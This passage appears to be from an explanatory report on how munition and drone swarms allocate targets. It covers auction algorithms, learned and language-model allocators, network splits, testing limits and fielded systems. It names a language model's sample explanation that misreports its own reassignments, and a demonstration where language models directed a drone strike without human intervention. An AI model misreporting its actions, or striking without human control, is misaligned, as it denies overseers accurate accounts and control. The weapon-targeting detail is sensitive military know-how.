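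Choi and colleagues proved that the process converges: it reaches a division in which no two units hold the same task and the lists stop changing. One condition of the proof is that a task never becomes more valuable to a unit because the unit has already taken another. This holds for the mill and the quarry, where each extra stop only causes delay. It fails if, say, a photograph of the quarry is useful only to a drone that has already photographed the mill. The drones can then outbid each other endlessly.

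The units must also be able to communicate with one another, directly or through relays. If the network stays fixed and the units go through each round together, the number of rounds is at most the number of tasks they can assign multiplied by the number of links in the longest relay path needed. For the two camera drones, that is at most three rounds. This limit may not hold if messages are lost, as the next section explains.

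Under these conditions, CBBA produces the same division as a central planner that repeatedly picks the highest-scoring pairing still available. The division's total score is at least half the best possible, provided the units also compute their scores from accurate and consistent information. If their information differs, CBBA can still prevent two units from taking the same task, but the total score may fall below half the best possible.

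The "best possible" score here is the best among arrangements that give each task to at most one unit, which excludes sending two munitions to A. The guarantee also concerns a total score that the units try to maximise. Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* that the guarantees are much weaker when the aim is to minimise the team's total travel distance.

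### What greedy bidding costs

A greedy method always takes the best next step without considering what that step rules out later. Suppose two targets, D and E, are worth 10 each. Unit 1 has a 0.9 chance of destroying D and a 0.8 chance of destroying E. Unit 2 has a 0.8 chance against D but only 0.1 against E.

| | Score for D | Score for E |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Unit 2 | 8 | 1 |

The highest score in the table is 9, so a greedy auction sends unit 1 to D. That leaves E for unit 2, with a score of 1, and the total is 10. The best pairing sends unit 1 to E and unit 2 to D. Unit 1's score is then one point lower, but the total is six points higher, at 16.

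Allowing both units to attack the same target wouldn't help. With unit 1 already going to D, unit 2 would add only 0.8 there, so it would still go to E.

The greedy auction can score lower than the best plan, but never less than half as much. Each pairing it picks rules out at most two pairings from the best plan, one that uses the same unit and one that uses the same target. Neither can score higher than the pairing the auction picked, or the auction would have picked it first. For example, suppose unit 1 scores 8.1 on target A and 8 on target B, while unit 2 scores 8 on A and 0 on B. The auction assigns unit 1 to A, which leaves unit 2 with B and gives a total of 8.1. The best plan assigns unit 1 to B and unit 2 to A, for a total of 16.

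A central planner with the whole table would find the 16. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, does this for any table with equal numbers of units and targets. However, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) explain in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* that either a coordinator or every unit must then have all the scores.

A commander may accept the poorer result so that the swarm doesn't depend on one computer. But either kind of method may be described as "optimised" in a sales brochure. Half the best score may mean that important targets survive, or that a unit attacks one with little chance of success. In the example, E faces an attack that will fail nine times out of ten. The score also doesn't account for where a munition that misses will land.

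### Sending several units to one target

CBBA suits the four munitions poorly. Munitions and targets can only be paired one to one, so the fourth munition would be left without a target, and the expected total would be 12.6 instead of 15.0.

Nguyen and colleagues describe an extension of CBBA for tasks that need more than one unit. In another method, GRAPE, units form groups around the tasks and keep switching groups until none would do better by switching alone. Only one unit can switch at a time, so GRAPE may need many rounds of messages.

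*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for accepting several changes to the division of targets in each round without letting them interfere with one another. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group supported the work and employs two of the four authors. Each unit starts from the division agreed so far and calculates how much it would gain by sending one of its weapons to a different target. It ranks these possible changes by gain and sends the list to the other units.

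Every unit then merges all the lists and accepts the proposal with the largest gain. It deletes any other proposal that uses the same weapon or affects the same targets, because the gains calculated for those proposals are no longer correct. It repeats this with the remaining proposals until none are left. Because all the units apply the same rule to the same lists, they should all reach the same result. The researchers proved that the gains of the accepted proposals can be added up, because a target's chance of survival depends only on the weapons sent to it, so changes that affect different targets don't alter each other's gains.

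With the four munitions, the first round sends munitions 1, 2 and 3 to A, B and C, if ties go to the lower-numbered munition. Munition 4's proposals all conflict with these, so it gets no target. In the second round, it proposes a second attack on A, which adds 2.4 and brings the total to 15.0, the best total.

The method can still get stuck. If units 1 and 2 attack D and E, as in the greedy auction, moving either unit alone would make the result worse. Only swapping their targets would raise the total from 10 to 16, but the method moves one unit at a time. Ahuja and colleagues' centralised search checks for swaps and for longer chains in which each unit takes over the next one's target.

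Mammadov and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. They compared it with GRAPE and the single-task auction by Choi and colleagues on 100 random problems with up to 30 targets, 15 units and ten weapons per unit. It usually reached a result in one round that the others only approached after three to six. In smaller problems, where a computer could check every possible division, the method came very close to the best one within one or two rounds. Fewer rounds mean less delay and fewer radio signals that could reveal a unit's position.

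The single-task auction was bound to do badly in this comparison, as the paper acknowledges, because it can't send two weapons to one target. A more serious problem is that the units accept nothing until they have received the lists from all the others, yet the paper assumes that a unit doesn't know how many others there are. It doesn't explain how a unit can then tell that it has them all. If one munition is shot down before it sends its list, the rest may keep waiting for it unless the designers add a time limit.

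### Bidding for groups of tasks

When drones bid for places to visit one place at a time, two of them can end up going to the same area. Rodriguez and colleagues let robots bid for groups of neighbouring places instead. All the robots start with the same map and sort the places into the same groups. A robot can then claim all or part of a group, or take all or part of one from another robot by offering a better bid.

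They simulated teams of 5, 10, 15 and 20 robots in 1,000 random worlds each. With their method, the robots typically travelled about 3% further in total than the shortest possible distance, compared with about 19–23% further with CBBA. Their method needed no more rounds of messages than CBBA.

The robots in these tests were identical, communicated perfectly, and visited fixed locations, so the results are more relevant to dividing a search than to dividing an attack on moving vehicles. The optimum also left some robots idle, because the only aim was to minimize total distance. An army that needed to finish quickly would probably prefer to use all of them.

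This choice between speed and economy can depend on a single setting, the number of tasks a unit may put on its list at once. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) examines this limit. With ten targets, perfect communication and a version of CBBA that doesn't require units to act in step, raising the limit from one task to 12 reduced the team's total effort by 19%, but the team took 46% longer to finish because some units had long lists while others had little to do. Two other methods showed the same pattern, and one of them took 94% longer. An officer who orders a swarm to search a valley "as quickly as possible" may not know that an engineer has already set this limit to favor economy.

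### Allocators that learn

Engineers can also train a program to divide the targets instead of writing a bidding rule. In reinforcement learning, the program runs through many simulated engagements, receives a reward when the outcome is good, and gradually adjusts to increase that reward. After training, it can divide the targets in a new situation without an auction.

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the defender's side, where a program chooses which incoming drones to intercept first. The simulation includes uncertain observations, different types of drone, areas that would suffer different amounts of damage, and actions that don't always work as intended.

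*A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) uses an architecture related to that of language models and reports better results than selected exact and approximate methods. An exact method by definition finds the best division of targets if it has time to finish, so a learned program can beat it only by being faster or by finding a better division when the exact method runs out of time.

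A learned program is harder to inspect than an auction. In the example with four munitions, a reader can calculate by hand that the spare munition moves to B when B's value passes 10. A trained network has no explicit rule for this, so its engineers can find the tipping point only by trying many values, and it may shift if C moves or a fourth vehicle appears. The reward also contains judgements about what matters. If the engineers never penalised the program for using three munitions where one would do, its training does not discourage this, and the officer who later enters the values may never learn of the omission.

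Autenrieb and Ostermann write that such programs are hard to use where safety is critical because they need large amounts of training data and their results are difficult to interpret. They suggest using a language model instead.

### Allocation by a language model

Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center tested a language model in a simulated defence of three sites, with ten interceptors against ten incoming targets. A central coordinator with complete information on every interceptor, target and site queried the model, so the coordination was not decentralised. At regular intervals, the model received the distances, speeds, threat levels, site priorities and previous assignments, and had to return a list giving each interceptor a target.

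Ordinary software checked the reply. If the format was wrong, the software repeated the query, and after repeated failures it switched to a classical solver. Each query took one to two seconds. The interceptors stopped all ten targets before any reached a protected site.

The result is limited evidence of the model's judgement. The classical methods did about equally well in the same scenario, and the targets did not try to evade. In the procedure the paper describes, the Hungarian algorithm also supplies the first division, and the model is instructed to keep the previous division unless a change is clearly better. The model made few changes. The paper presents this consistency as a strength, but a program that copied the Hungarian algorithm's answer would have been just as consistent. The test is also a poor guide to what current models could do, because it used gpt-4o-mini, a small model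 from 2024.

According to the paper, one advantage is that nobody has to set numerical weights for distance, speed and priority. But the instructions still weight these factors in words, by telling the model to prefer short distances and to protect the most important sites first, and nobody can say exactly how the model balances these preferences. A small change in the wording could have the same effect as changing B's value from 6 to 11, without anyone noticing.

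The model's explanations are also meant to make its choices easier to understand, but they need checking. In the paper's sample reply, the explanation says that two interceptors have been reassigned, but the list returned with it is identical to the previous one. The sample is only an illustration, but a similar explanation from a real system would mislead an investigator who relied on it.

Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes a demonstration in California where language models also directed an attack with real explosives. It was run by Scout AI, the maker of the Fury Orchestrator. After a person entered a command, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and on drones. One drone found an unarmed truck and blew it up, without human intervention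 during the attack. Since there was only one target, the demonstration didn't test how the models would divide several. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably. The auctions and solvers described above are easier to check, since an engineer can repeat the calculation and see whether the answer is the same.

### What "decided" means here

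When a swarm uses an auction to assign two munitions to B, the munitions only calculate and compare scores, though saying that the swarm "decided" may suggest that they discussed and judged B. The staff gave B a value of 11, and an engineer, perhaps years earlier, wrote the formula that turns values and chances of success into scores. The munitions' positions affected those chances. No person chose the pairing, which resulted from the value, the formula and the positions together.

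The order in which messages arrive can matter too. In theory, it doesn't change the final result of CBBA if the bids are all different, the information stays the same and the units have time to finish. In flight, though, the units' scores change as they move, and their time to negotiate is limited. Suppose munition 1 is already on its way to B, and the swarm uses an auction that allows a second munition per target. Munition 2 bids 2.64 for the second place. Munition 4 is slightly better placed, with a 0.62 chance of success, and bids 2.73. Munition 4 goes to B if its message arrives before the time limit, but if a hill blocks the signal for a second too long, munition 2 goes instead. Nobody intended that difference, and the final list of pairings won't show what caused it. To find out, an investigator would need the values, the scores, the bids and the times at which each unit received them.

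The same calculation determines how many munitions, if any, go to each target. An officer who orders an attack on A, B and C without limiting the number of munitions per target therefore does not choose how much explosive force each will receive.

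## Searching an area, losing units and losing contact: how the division changes in flight

A swarm's first division of the work may not last until the attack. Units crash or get shot down, new vehicles appear, and hills or jammers cut the links the munitions use to exchange bids. Under some orders, the swarm has to find its targets before it can divide them.

### Dividing a search area

When an officer names only a class of target and an area, software has to decide which unit searches which part of the area, a task engineers call coverage allocation. *Coverage control for mobile sensing networks* (Cortés, Martínez and colleagues, 2002) sets out the standard method. Each unit works out its region, which is all the points nearer to it than to any other unit. It then flies towards the region's weighted centre, the average position of those points when important points count for more. Because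 the movement changes the regions, the units repeat both steps until none needs to move.

Suppose two camera drones have to watch a 12 km road on which every stretch matters equally. They start at km 1 and km 3. Drone 1 is nearer to everything up to km 2 and is already at the centre of that stretch. Drone 2 has the other 10 km, so it flies to the centre of its stretch, at km 7. The halfway point between the drones is now km 4, so they move to the centres of their new stretches, at km 2 and km 8. The moves get smaller each time, and the drones settle at km 3 and km 9, each watching half the road.

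Each drone needs only its neighbours' positions, so the swarm doesn't need an auction. If drone 2 crashes, the whole road becomes drone 1's region. Drone 1 flies to km 6, but the ends of the road are then 6 km from the nearest camera instead of 3 km.

People supply the map of where searching matters most, which gives every point a weight, such as the probability of finding something there. Suppose only three places on the road matter: a farm track at km 0 with a weight of 1, and a bridge at km 8 and a crossroads at km 12, each with a weight of 9. If the drones start at km 0 and km 1, drone 1 stays at the track and drone 2 settles at km 10, between the bridge and the crossroads. If they start at km 9 and km 12 instead, one settles at km 7.2, close to the bridge, and the other stays at the crossroads.

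The method squares each place's distance from the nearest drone, multiplies it by the place's weight and adds up the results. It tries to make this total as small as possible. The total is 72 in the first case and 57.6 in the second, but the drones in the first case stay where they are because no small move would reduce it. Cortés and colleagues proved that the total keeps falling until the units settle. They acknowledge that the result may be only a local best, so two swarms with the same map can watch the same road differently if they come from different ends of it.

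The map also affects which objects are put on the target list. The recognition software in the earlier example wrongly accepts 1% of civilian vehicles as targets, so searching a road with 200 of them adds two false targets on average, while searching a track with 20 adds 0.2. An officer who gives the busy road a high weight because the air-defence unit will probably use it also exposes more civilians to the software's mistakes.

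### What makes a swarm divide the work again

With munitions 1 and 2 heading for A, munition 3 for B and munition 4 for C, the expected total is 15.0. If defenders shoot down munition 3 and the others keep their targets, the total falls to 11.4. Moving munition 2 from A to B raises it to 12.6.

A new detection can have a similar effect. Suppose the munitions find a fourth air-defence vehicle, D, with a value of 7. A first attack on D adds 4.2, more than the 2.4 from a second attack on A, so munition 2 turns towards D. This is allowed only if the order covers the target class rather than just A, B and C.

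A missed strike is harder for the swarm to respond to. If munition 3 explodes beside B without destroying it, munition 2 would again be more useful at B than at A. But munition 3 can no longer report anything, so another unit has to see B and tell a damaged vehicle from a working one, perhaps through smoke.

Civilian systems use similar triggers. *Mission Planning and Execution in Heterogeneous Teams of Aerial Robots* (2023) describes drones that inspect power lines. Their software replans whenever a task arrives or changes, and whenever a drone finishes a task, loses or regains contact, or has a battery fault.

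A problem with one unit can change the plans of others. *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (2025) describes a simulation in which the loss of one drone left two tasks unfinished. Another drone added them to its own sequence, which disrupted the order of its work. In an attack, such a change could make a munition reach its target later than the officer expected, when different people may be nearby.

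### Switching back and forth

A swarm that responds to every change may never settle on a division of targets. Suppose B is worth 11 if it carries the long-range radar and 6 if it doesn't, and the software weights the two values by its estimate of how likely the radar is. At a probability of 0.8, B's value is exactly 10, which makes the spare munition equally useful at A and B. If the estimate fluctuates between 0.78 and 0.82 as the camera's view changes, B's value moves between 9.9 and 10.1. The munition then turns back and forth between A and B, although nothing on the ground has changed.

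In *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009) warn that replanning on noisy sensor data can make assignments flip constantly, which engineers call churning, and in extreme cases never settle. They also warn that constant reassignment can lead human operators to make more errors. For example, an operator who approves an attack by munition 2 on A may see it heading for B on the screen a second later.

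Churning also wastes fuel. If the first division had the shortest total distance and the units were flying straight to their destinations, any later switch can only add to that distance, as *Global Sensitivity Analysis for the Linear Assignment Problem* (2020) explains.

Designers can require a minimum gain before a unit switches. If the gain must be at least 0.1, the spare munition leaves A for B only when the estimated probability of the radar reaches about 0.88, and it returns only when the estimate falls to about 0.72. Small fluctuations around 0.8 then have no effect, but the swarm also responds more slowly to real changes. The power-line system similarly uses a timer so that a brief loss of contact doesn't trigger a new plan.

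### When the network splits

Suppose a ridge separates the four munitions into two pairs before they agree on a division. Munitions 1 and 2 can exchange messages, as can 3 and 4, but no message crosses the ridge. Each pair treats the other as lost and divides the three targets between its own two munitions. The best plan for two munitions is to send one to A and one to B, with an expected value of 9.6. Both pairs make the same calculation, so both choose A and B.

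| Target | Munitions, full contact | Expected value | Munitions, split network | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| B | 1 | 3.6 | 2 | 5.04 |
| C | 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 15.0 | 4 | 13.44 |

No munition attacks C, so the chance of destroying all three vehicles drops from about 30% to zero, and the people near B face two warheads instead of one. The expected value falls by only about a tenth, so that figure alone makes the failure look minor. A limit of one munition per target would not have prevented the failure, because each pair's assignment would have satisfied it. Each pair's records would also show a correct calculation, so an investigator would need both sets to find out what went wrong.

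If the munitions had agreed on the original division before losing contact, they could keep to it and still achieve 15.0. But the others receive no signal from a munition whether it has crashed or is only behind a ridge. If munitions 3 and 4 have crashed, munitions 1 and 2 should stop doubling up on A and send one of the pair to B. Keeping to the original division in that case gives an expected value 1.2 lower than switching. But if munitions 3 and 4 are still on their way to B and C, the same switch lowers the expected value by 0.96. If both pairs start again from scratch, the loss is the full 1.56.

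Contact may return in time for the pairs to compare their claims and send one munition to C, or only after all four have begun their final attacks.

### Old bids and shared errors

Outdated messages can lead to bad allocations. In CBBA, the auction method described earlier, munition 3's winning bid for B stays on the others' records after munition 3 crashes. If no other munition can beat that bid, B remains allocated to a munition that no longer exists. Designers can make old bids expire, but if they expire too soon, a working munition that is out of contact behind a hill loses its bid and another one takes the same target. A bid can also become outdated because B has driven away and munition 3 is no longer the closest.

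Perfect communication does not protect against an error that all the units share. Suppose a tractor with a raised loader matches the target profile. Munition 1 adds it to the target list, which it sends to the others. If they check the tractor with the same software, they may well make the same mistake, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

How much a second check helps depends on whether the two munitions' errors are independent. In the earlier example, the software wrongly accepts 1% of the valley's 200 civilian vehicles as targets. If two munitions had to accept an object before it joined the list, and their errors were independent, only one civilian vehicle in 10,000 would be accepted. The expected number of false targets would fall from 2 to 0.02. If both munitions always made the same mistakes, it would remain 2. Using different viewing angles or types of sensor can make the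 errors less alike, but adding a second copy of the same software does not make them independent.

### Experiments with poor communication

*Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication* (Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations of five methods to measure how much allocation suffers when messages fail to arrive. The US Air Force Research Laboratory supported the study. Messages failed independently in one model of poor communication and in bursts in another, while in a third, reception depended on distance and signal fluctuations. The units either visited known targets or had to find the targets first, with 50 runs for each condition. The researchers recorded the longest distance any unit travelled and the most messages any unit sent.

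No method was best in all conditions. When targets were known and communication was good, a version of CBBA that doesn't require units to act in step was generally best at keeping the longest route short. In searches with poor communication, the simpler single-task auction was usually preferable because it needed fewer messages. An officer told that a manufacturer chose "the best algorithm" should ask which task and radio conditions it was best for.

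*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) reports larger differences. In one of its tests, four robots had to agree on a division of ten targets before moving. A division counted as stable if it was complete, free of conflicts and unchanged over a series of checks. When half the messages failed to arrive, two of the five methods tested reached a stable division in all 100 trials. The version of CBBA that had done well in the earlier comparison did so in only 9 trials, and the other two methods in 4 and 3.

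The two robust methods depend less on messages because each robot works out a plan for the others as well as for itself. In one of these methods, the robots send no allocation messages. Each robot is given the same target locations and the starting positions of all the robots, runs the same calculation and gets the same answer. This advantage weakens once the robots' information differs, and if the shared information is wrong, they all agree on the wrong plan.

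Poor communication also caused duplicate work after the robots had set off. When communication was degraded, even the best method averaged more than one repeat visit per ten-target mission, because robots did not always receive the message that another had finished a task. A repeat visit uses some of a camera drone's battery, but a munition that repeats an attack brings a second warhead to the target.

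Settings that work well on a perfect network can be worse than the alternatives when messages are lost. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* examined the effect of losing a quarter of messages. For two methods, the setting with the least total travel changed from up to 12 tasks on each robot's list to two. Keeping the longer lists increased total travel by 14.4% and 7.2%, probably because lost messages left more outdated claims. Nayak and colleagues chose their settings under perfect communication, so other settings might have coped better with message loss than their results show.

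If almost no messages will get through, the units can follow rules set beforehand. *Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems With Very Low Communication* (Bapat, Bora and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a sports team's playbook. Each unit has the full list of tasks, the number of units and its own identification number, so it can calculate its share without contacting the others. When it finishes, it checks the other units' tasks in case those units have been destroyed. A munition that explodes on its first target can't make these checks. The paper also distinguishes between the time when all the tasks are finished and the time when at least one unit has information that they are. When communication is poor, the second can come much later, so a commander may order another attack on targets that are already destroyed.

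Putting one unit in charge does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Self-organised Communication-aware Control Structures for Robot Swarms*, a thesis funded by Dstl, Kelly (2025) simulated swarms that could vary how centralised they were and found that more centralisation did not guarantee better performance.

### Coordinating with fewer messages

Other researchers try to reduce the number of messages units send. In ordinary CBBA, every unit sends its records in every round, even if nothing has changed. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) lets a unit transmit only when its list of bids or winners has changed. In simulations with 5 to 50 units, this cut transmissions by up to 52% when each unit could take one task, and by up to 40% when it could take four or more. The units travelled the same average distance as with ordinary CBBA.

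These simulations did not measure the drawback of sending fewer messages. When a repeated message is lost, the next round supplies the missing information. If a unit transmits a change only once and the message fails, its neighbours may keep an outdated record. They also cannot tell whether a silent unit has nothing new to report or has crashed. Sao and colleagues leave packet loss to future work.

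*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aznar, Pujol and Díez, 2026) describes robots that negotiate only after a significant event, such as a finished task, a failed action or the discovery of an important target. They negotiate more often when their claims to tasks conflict and less often when the situation is calm. In simulation, they completed about as many tasks as robots that communicated heavily, often with roughly a tenth of the network traffic.

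A swarm can also collect several new tasks before dividing them. *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tested this with four simulated robots and 50 tasks, most of which appeared during the mission. When a new task arrived about every 13 seconds, waiting for a batch of four delayed the average new task by 20 to 24 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 300 metres in that time. When tasks arrived much faster and no task had to wait more than ten seconds for its batch, one method needed 19% less computing and added only 1.4 seconds of delay.

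### What testing can show

An army that wants to use a swarm needs evidence that the swarm will behave acceptably. Simulation, field trials and formal proof each provide a different kind of evidence.

Simulation lets testers run thousands of missions, including rare combinations of failures that would be dangerous or expensive to stage, but the results depend on what the simulation includes. In the batching study, all 3,000 simulated missions finished when calculations took no time. When the same missions included measured computing times, 60 did not finish. Of these, 59 were among the 750 missions that used the version of CBBA for units that don't act in step, so that version's failure rate rose from zero to almost 8%.

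Other omissions could matter as much. Lott and Honary's comparison of six methods assumes that the ground has no obstacles and that messages that prevent collisions always arrive, even when other messages fail. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a real swarm would have to deal with obstacles and with the loss of those messages.

Field trials include real radios, weather and sensors, but testers can run far fewer of them. Suppose a swarm completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of doing this. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, an army that carried out 1,000 attacks would expect ten failures. To support a rate below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Eight weeks of trials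 at five flights a day would yield only 280.

The trials also have to be independent, so 75 flights with four munitions each don't count as 300 trials. The munitions on one flight share their software, the weather and the scene below, so a condition that causes an error in one may cause it in all of them. The result applies only to the conditions tested, including the amount of civilian traffic, and a software update can make it unreliable.

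A formal proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions, including cases no tester has thought of. The proof for CBBA, for example, shows that it always reaches a division without conflicts if the network stays fixed and connected. Sao and colleagues extend the proof to their version, which sends fewer messages, under the same condition. Neither proof applies to the two pairs of munitions, because their network has split. The proofs also cover only the published algorithms, and programmers may make mistakes when they turn these into software. Nor do the proofs show that the targets were identified correctly, so a division without conflicts can still include a tractor.

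These kinds of evidence can support one another. Engineers can prove that no munition will begin an attack outside the boundary if its position estimate is correct, then use field trials to measure how often jamming makes that estimate wrong. Simulations can show what happens when several munitions have wrong estimates at once. None of these methods tests the target profile, which requires recorded images from places like the one where the army will use the swarm.

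### Is swarm behaviour too unpredictable?

Critics of military swarms often argue that testing cannot be enough because a swarm's behaviour emerges from interactions between its units, and no unit's program describes what the group will do. In their view, engineers could understand every line of a munition's software and still fail to foresee how 40 munitions will behave together.

The examples above lend the argument some support. Two drones watched the road badly because of where they had started, and the four munitions left C alone although each pair had made the best choice for itself. The number of possible situations also grows very quickly with the size of the swarm. Four munitions have six links, each of which may work or fail, giving 64 combinations. Forty have 780 links and about 10²³⁵ combinations, so testers can try only a tiny fraction.

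The reply to the argument from emergence is that people can set bounds on a swarm's behaviour without predicting it in detail. Cortés and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work on "emerging behaviors", in which researchers designed rules by trial and error and could not prove that the rules worked. With their method, an engineer may not be able to predict a drone's exact route but can prove that the group will settle. Similarly, much of the uncertainty in an auction comes from not knowing the bids and message times in advance. The argument applies more strongly to units that simply react to one another, or that learned their behaviour in simulation, because engineers have fewer explicit rules from which to derive a bound.

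How useful a limit is depends on whether a munition can enforce it alone. Each munition can check its own position against a boundary and its clock against a time limit, even after losing contact with the others. But it cannot enforce a limit of one munition per target without information about the others, so that limit fails in the split network. A rule against attacking civilians is even harder to enforce, because the munition can check only whether an object matches its target profile.

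An officer who wants a firm upper limit on the force at one target therefore has to assume that every munition that could reach it will go there. For A, that means four warheads, and the officer may be able to judge whether the harm they would cause is acceptable. With 40 munitions, the limit is 40 warheads beside one house, and the officer would probably have to reject the attack. Restricting each munition to one or two targets before launch would give a much lower limit, but the swarm would be less able to replace the munitions it loses.

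## Finding out what a given system leaves to the drones

People outside the army or company that runs a swarm can rarely test it, so they have to judge it from press releases, videos and news reports. These often use the same words for very different arrangements. Five questions help to tell the arrangements apart.

1. Who chose the specific target? A person did so only if somebody looked at that object, or at an image of it, and judged what it was. Drawing an area on a map or naming a class of target is not enough.
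2. Who paired the units with the targets? An operator may have assigned each drone, a planner may have fixed the order before launch, or the drones may have settled it in flight.
3. Who released the weapon? It helps to ask what happens if the operator does nothing. If the attack goes ahead anyway, the last human decision came earlier, perhaps at launch.
4. What did the units exchange? Drones that exchange nothing and can't observe one another can't coordinate, however neatly they fly. Knowing one another's positions lets them avoid collisions, but to divide targets again they also need to know which targets the others have taken and which units have dropped out.
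5. Who is the source of the claim? A manufacturer, an army, a state broadcaster and a soldier who uses the system know different things, and some of them gain from a good story.

### Coordination without messages

Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile entered service more than 20 years ago. In a salvo, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. The Straits Times, in an article reprinted from The Economist, treats this as the simplest level of swarming because it keeps the missiles from all attacking the same vehicle. The article does not explain how the missiles find their targets or whether they communicate in flight.

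A rule like this can work without messages, but only if every missile has the same list. Suppose three missiles attack A, B and C, and a hill hides A from missile 2. Missile 2 then ranks B first and C second, so it attacks C. Missile 3 sees all three vehicles and also attacks C, the third on its list. Nothing attacks B, although every missile followed the rule.

The V2U, a Russian attack drone, keeps its place in a queue by watching the coloured wings of the drones ahead. Each colour stands for a place in the order of targets. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first drone's target. The drones can coordinate this way without transmitting anything, so radio jamming can't block the signal. The Straits Times does not say who ranks the targets or whether a person looks at them first.

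### What the Golden Horde bombs chose

In late 2016 the US military released small Perdix drones from the air, 100 of them according to RUSI and 103 according to the United Nations study that described planners drawing a box for them. RUSI credits a new graphics chip with letting small drones process data on board. A year earlier, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School had controlled 50 drones from one ground station, but those drones could do little computing of their own. The Perdix test demonstrated group flight and had no targets to strike, so it is poor evidence of how a swarm would divide an attack.

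The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme did involve strikes. It modified guided bombs to communicate with each other, then dropped two, four and six of them in three successive tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL 2021) describes the first test, on 15 December 2020. The two bombs made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Under rules that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, the jammer was not a top-priority target, so the bombs worked together to identify the two targets that were. But because of an incorrect software load, the new target positions never reached the bombs' navigation systems, and both bombs hit a preset failsafe point instead.

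The laboratory called this a critical first step and, in its headline, a demonstration of "collaborative weapon technologies". Both descriptions are fair, since the bombs did communicate and rank targets, but the headline did not mention that the bombs missed.

Golden Horde bombs coordinate through "plays", preset behaviours that a group of weapons can switch on or off when certain conditions are met. The bombs can use only plays from an approved list, which is why AFRL calls them semi-autonomous. How much the list restricts them depends on the plays in it. If one play is for a spare munition to attack any radar that appears during the flight, a person has approved that rule, but the munition may apply it to a vehicle that nobody has seen.

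Something like this may have happened in the second test, in February 2021. According to AFRL, four bombs identified a "pop-up target", assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. AFRL does not say whether anyone had located all the targets before the flight. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* is clearer about the third test, in May 2021, in which the bombs struck "each planned target". A ground station also sent the six bombs a new high-priority target during that flight (AFRL 2021), and two bombs hit one target together.

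The same kind of bomb thus received a target from the ground in May and apparently found its own in February. The answer to who chose the target in one attack may therefore not hold for the next, even with the same weapon.

The Air Force had no plans at the time to put the technology into service on these bombs. It cancelled demonstrations with decoy missiles and moved the programme into a simulation environment called the Colosseum.

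### Swarms in combat

The Straits Times credits Israel with the first use of a drone swarm in combat, in Gaza in 2021, to track down groups firing rockets for Hamas, but says it is unclear how the drones communicated. "Track down" could mean that the drones struck people or only found them for others to strike. So the claim that this was the first combat swarm rests on very little public detail.

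More is known about Swarmer, whose software Ukrainian forces use. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an online summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says one unit had used the system more than 100 times. A typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator sets a zone to search, picks targets in the reconnaissance drone's video, orders the strike and can abort it. The software decides when each bomber acts, based on the bomber's distance from the target, its battery and its remaining bombs.

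"The rest" includes when to stop as well as the order of attack. The bombers continue until their software judges that the target has been destroyed. Each can carry up to 25 small bombs, so a single command could lead to as many as 50 explosions in one place. The operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, so a command to abort may arrive late.

The summary's subtitle describes drones that "strike on initiative", which suggests that they choose whom to attack, but according to the account below it, the operator chooses. That account also differs from the task Swarmer's chief executive described, in which ten drones search an area for tanks and strike them. An investigator cannot tell from the company's name alone which arrangement a unit used.

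Reported swarm sizes also need careful reading. Swarmer designed its software for up to 690 drones and has tested it with 25, but a typical mission uses three.

Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, leaves less to the drones. They plan their own routes to a predefined area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they are ordered to strike targets the operator has identified. The Straits Times does not say whether the operator also assigns each drone its target. If the operator does, the drones coordinate only their flight.

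Some large attacks have been called swarms on even less evidence. In 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used 117 partly autonomous drones against Russian bombers on their airfields. RUSI calls the attack "swarm-like", and the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) opens with it as an example of the power of drone warfare, but neither describes the drones exchanging information. On 13 March 2026, Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones along a narrow front. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, though the number of drones alone is not evidence of that.

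### Five points on a tank

The American company Auterion has shown its Nemyx swarm software in two well-publicised demonstrations. A Bloomberg reporter watched one on a farm in Maryland, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) is a Ukrainian translation of her article. Five small drones flew in a V formation towards a working British Cold War tank. On a handheld screen, the operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera and marked five points on the tank. He then lifted a safety cover and pressed one button.

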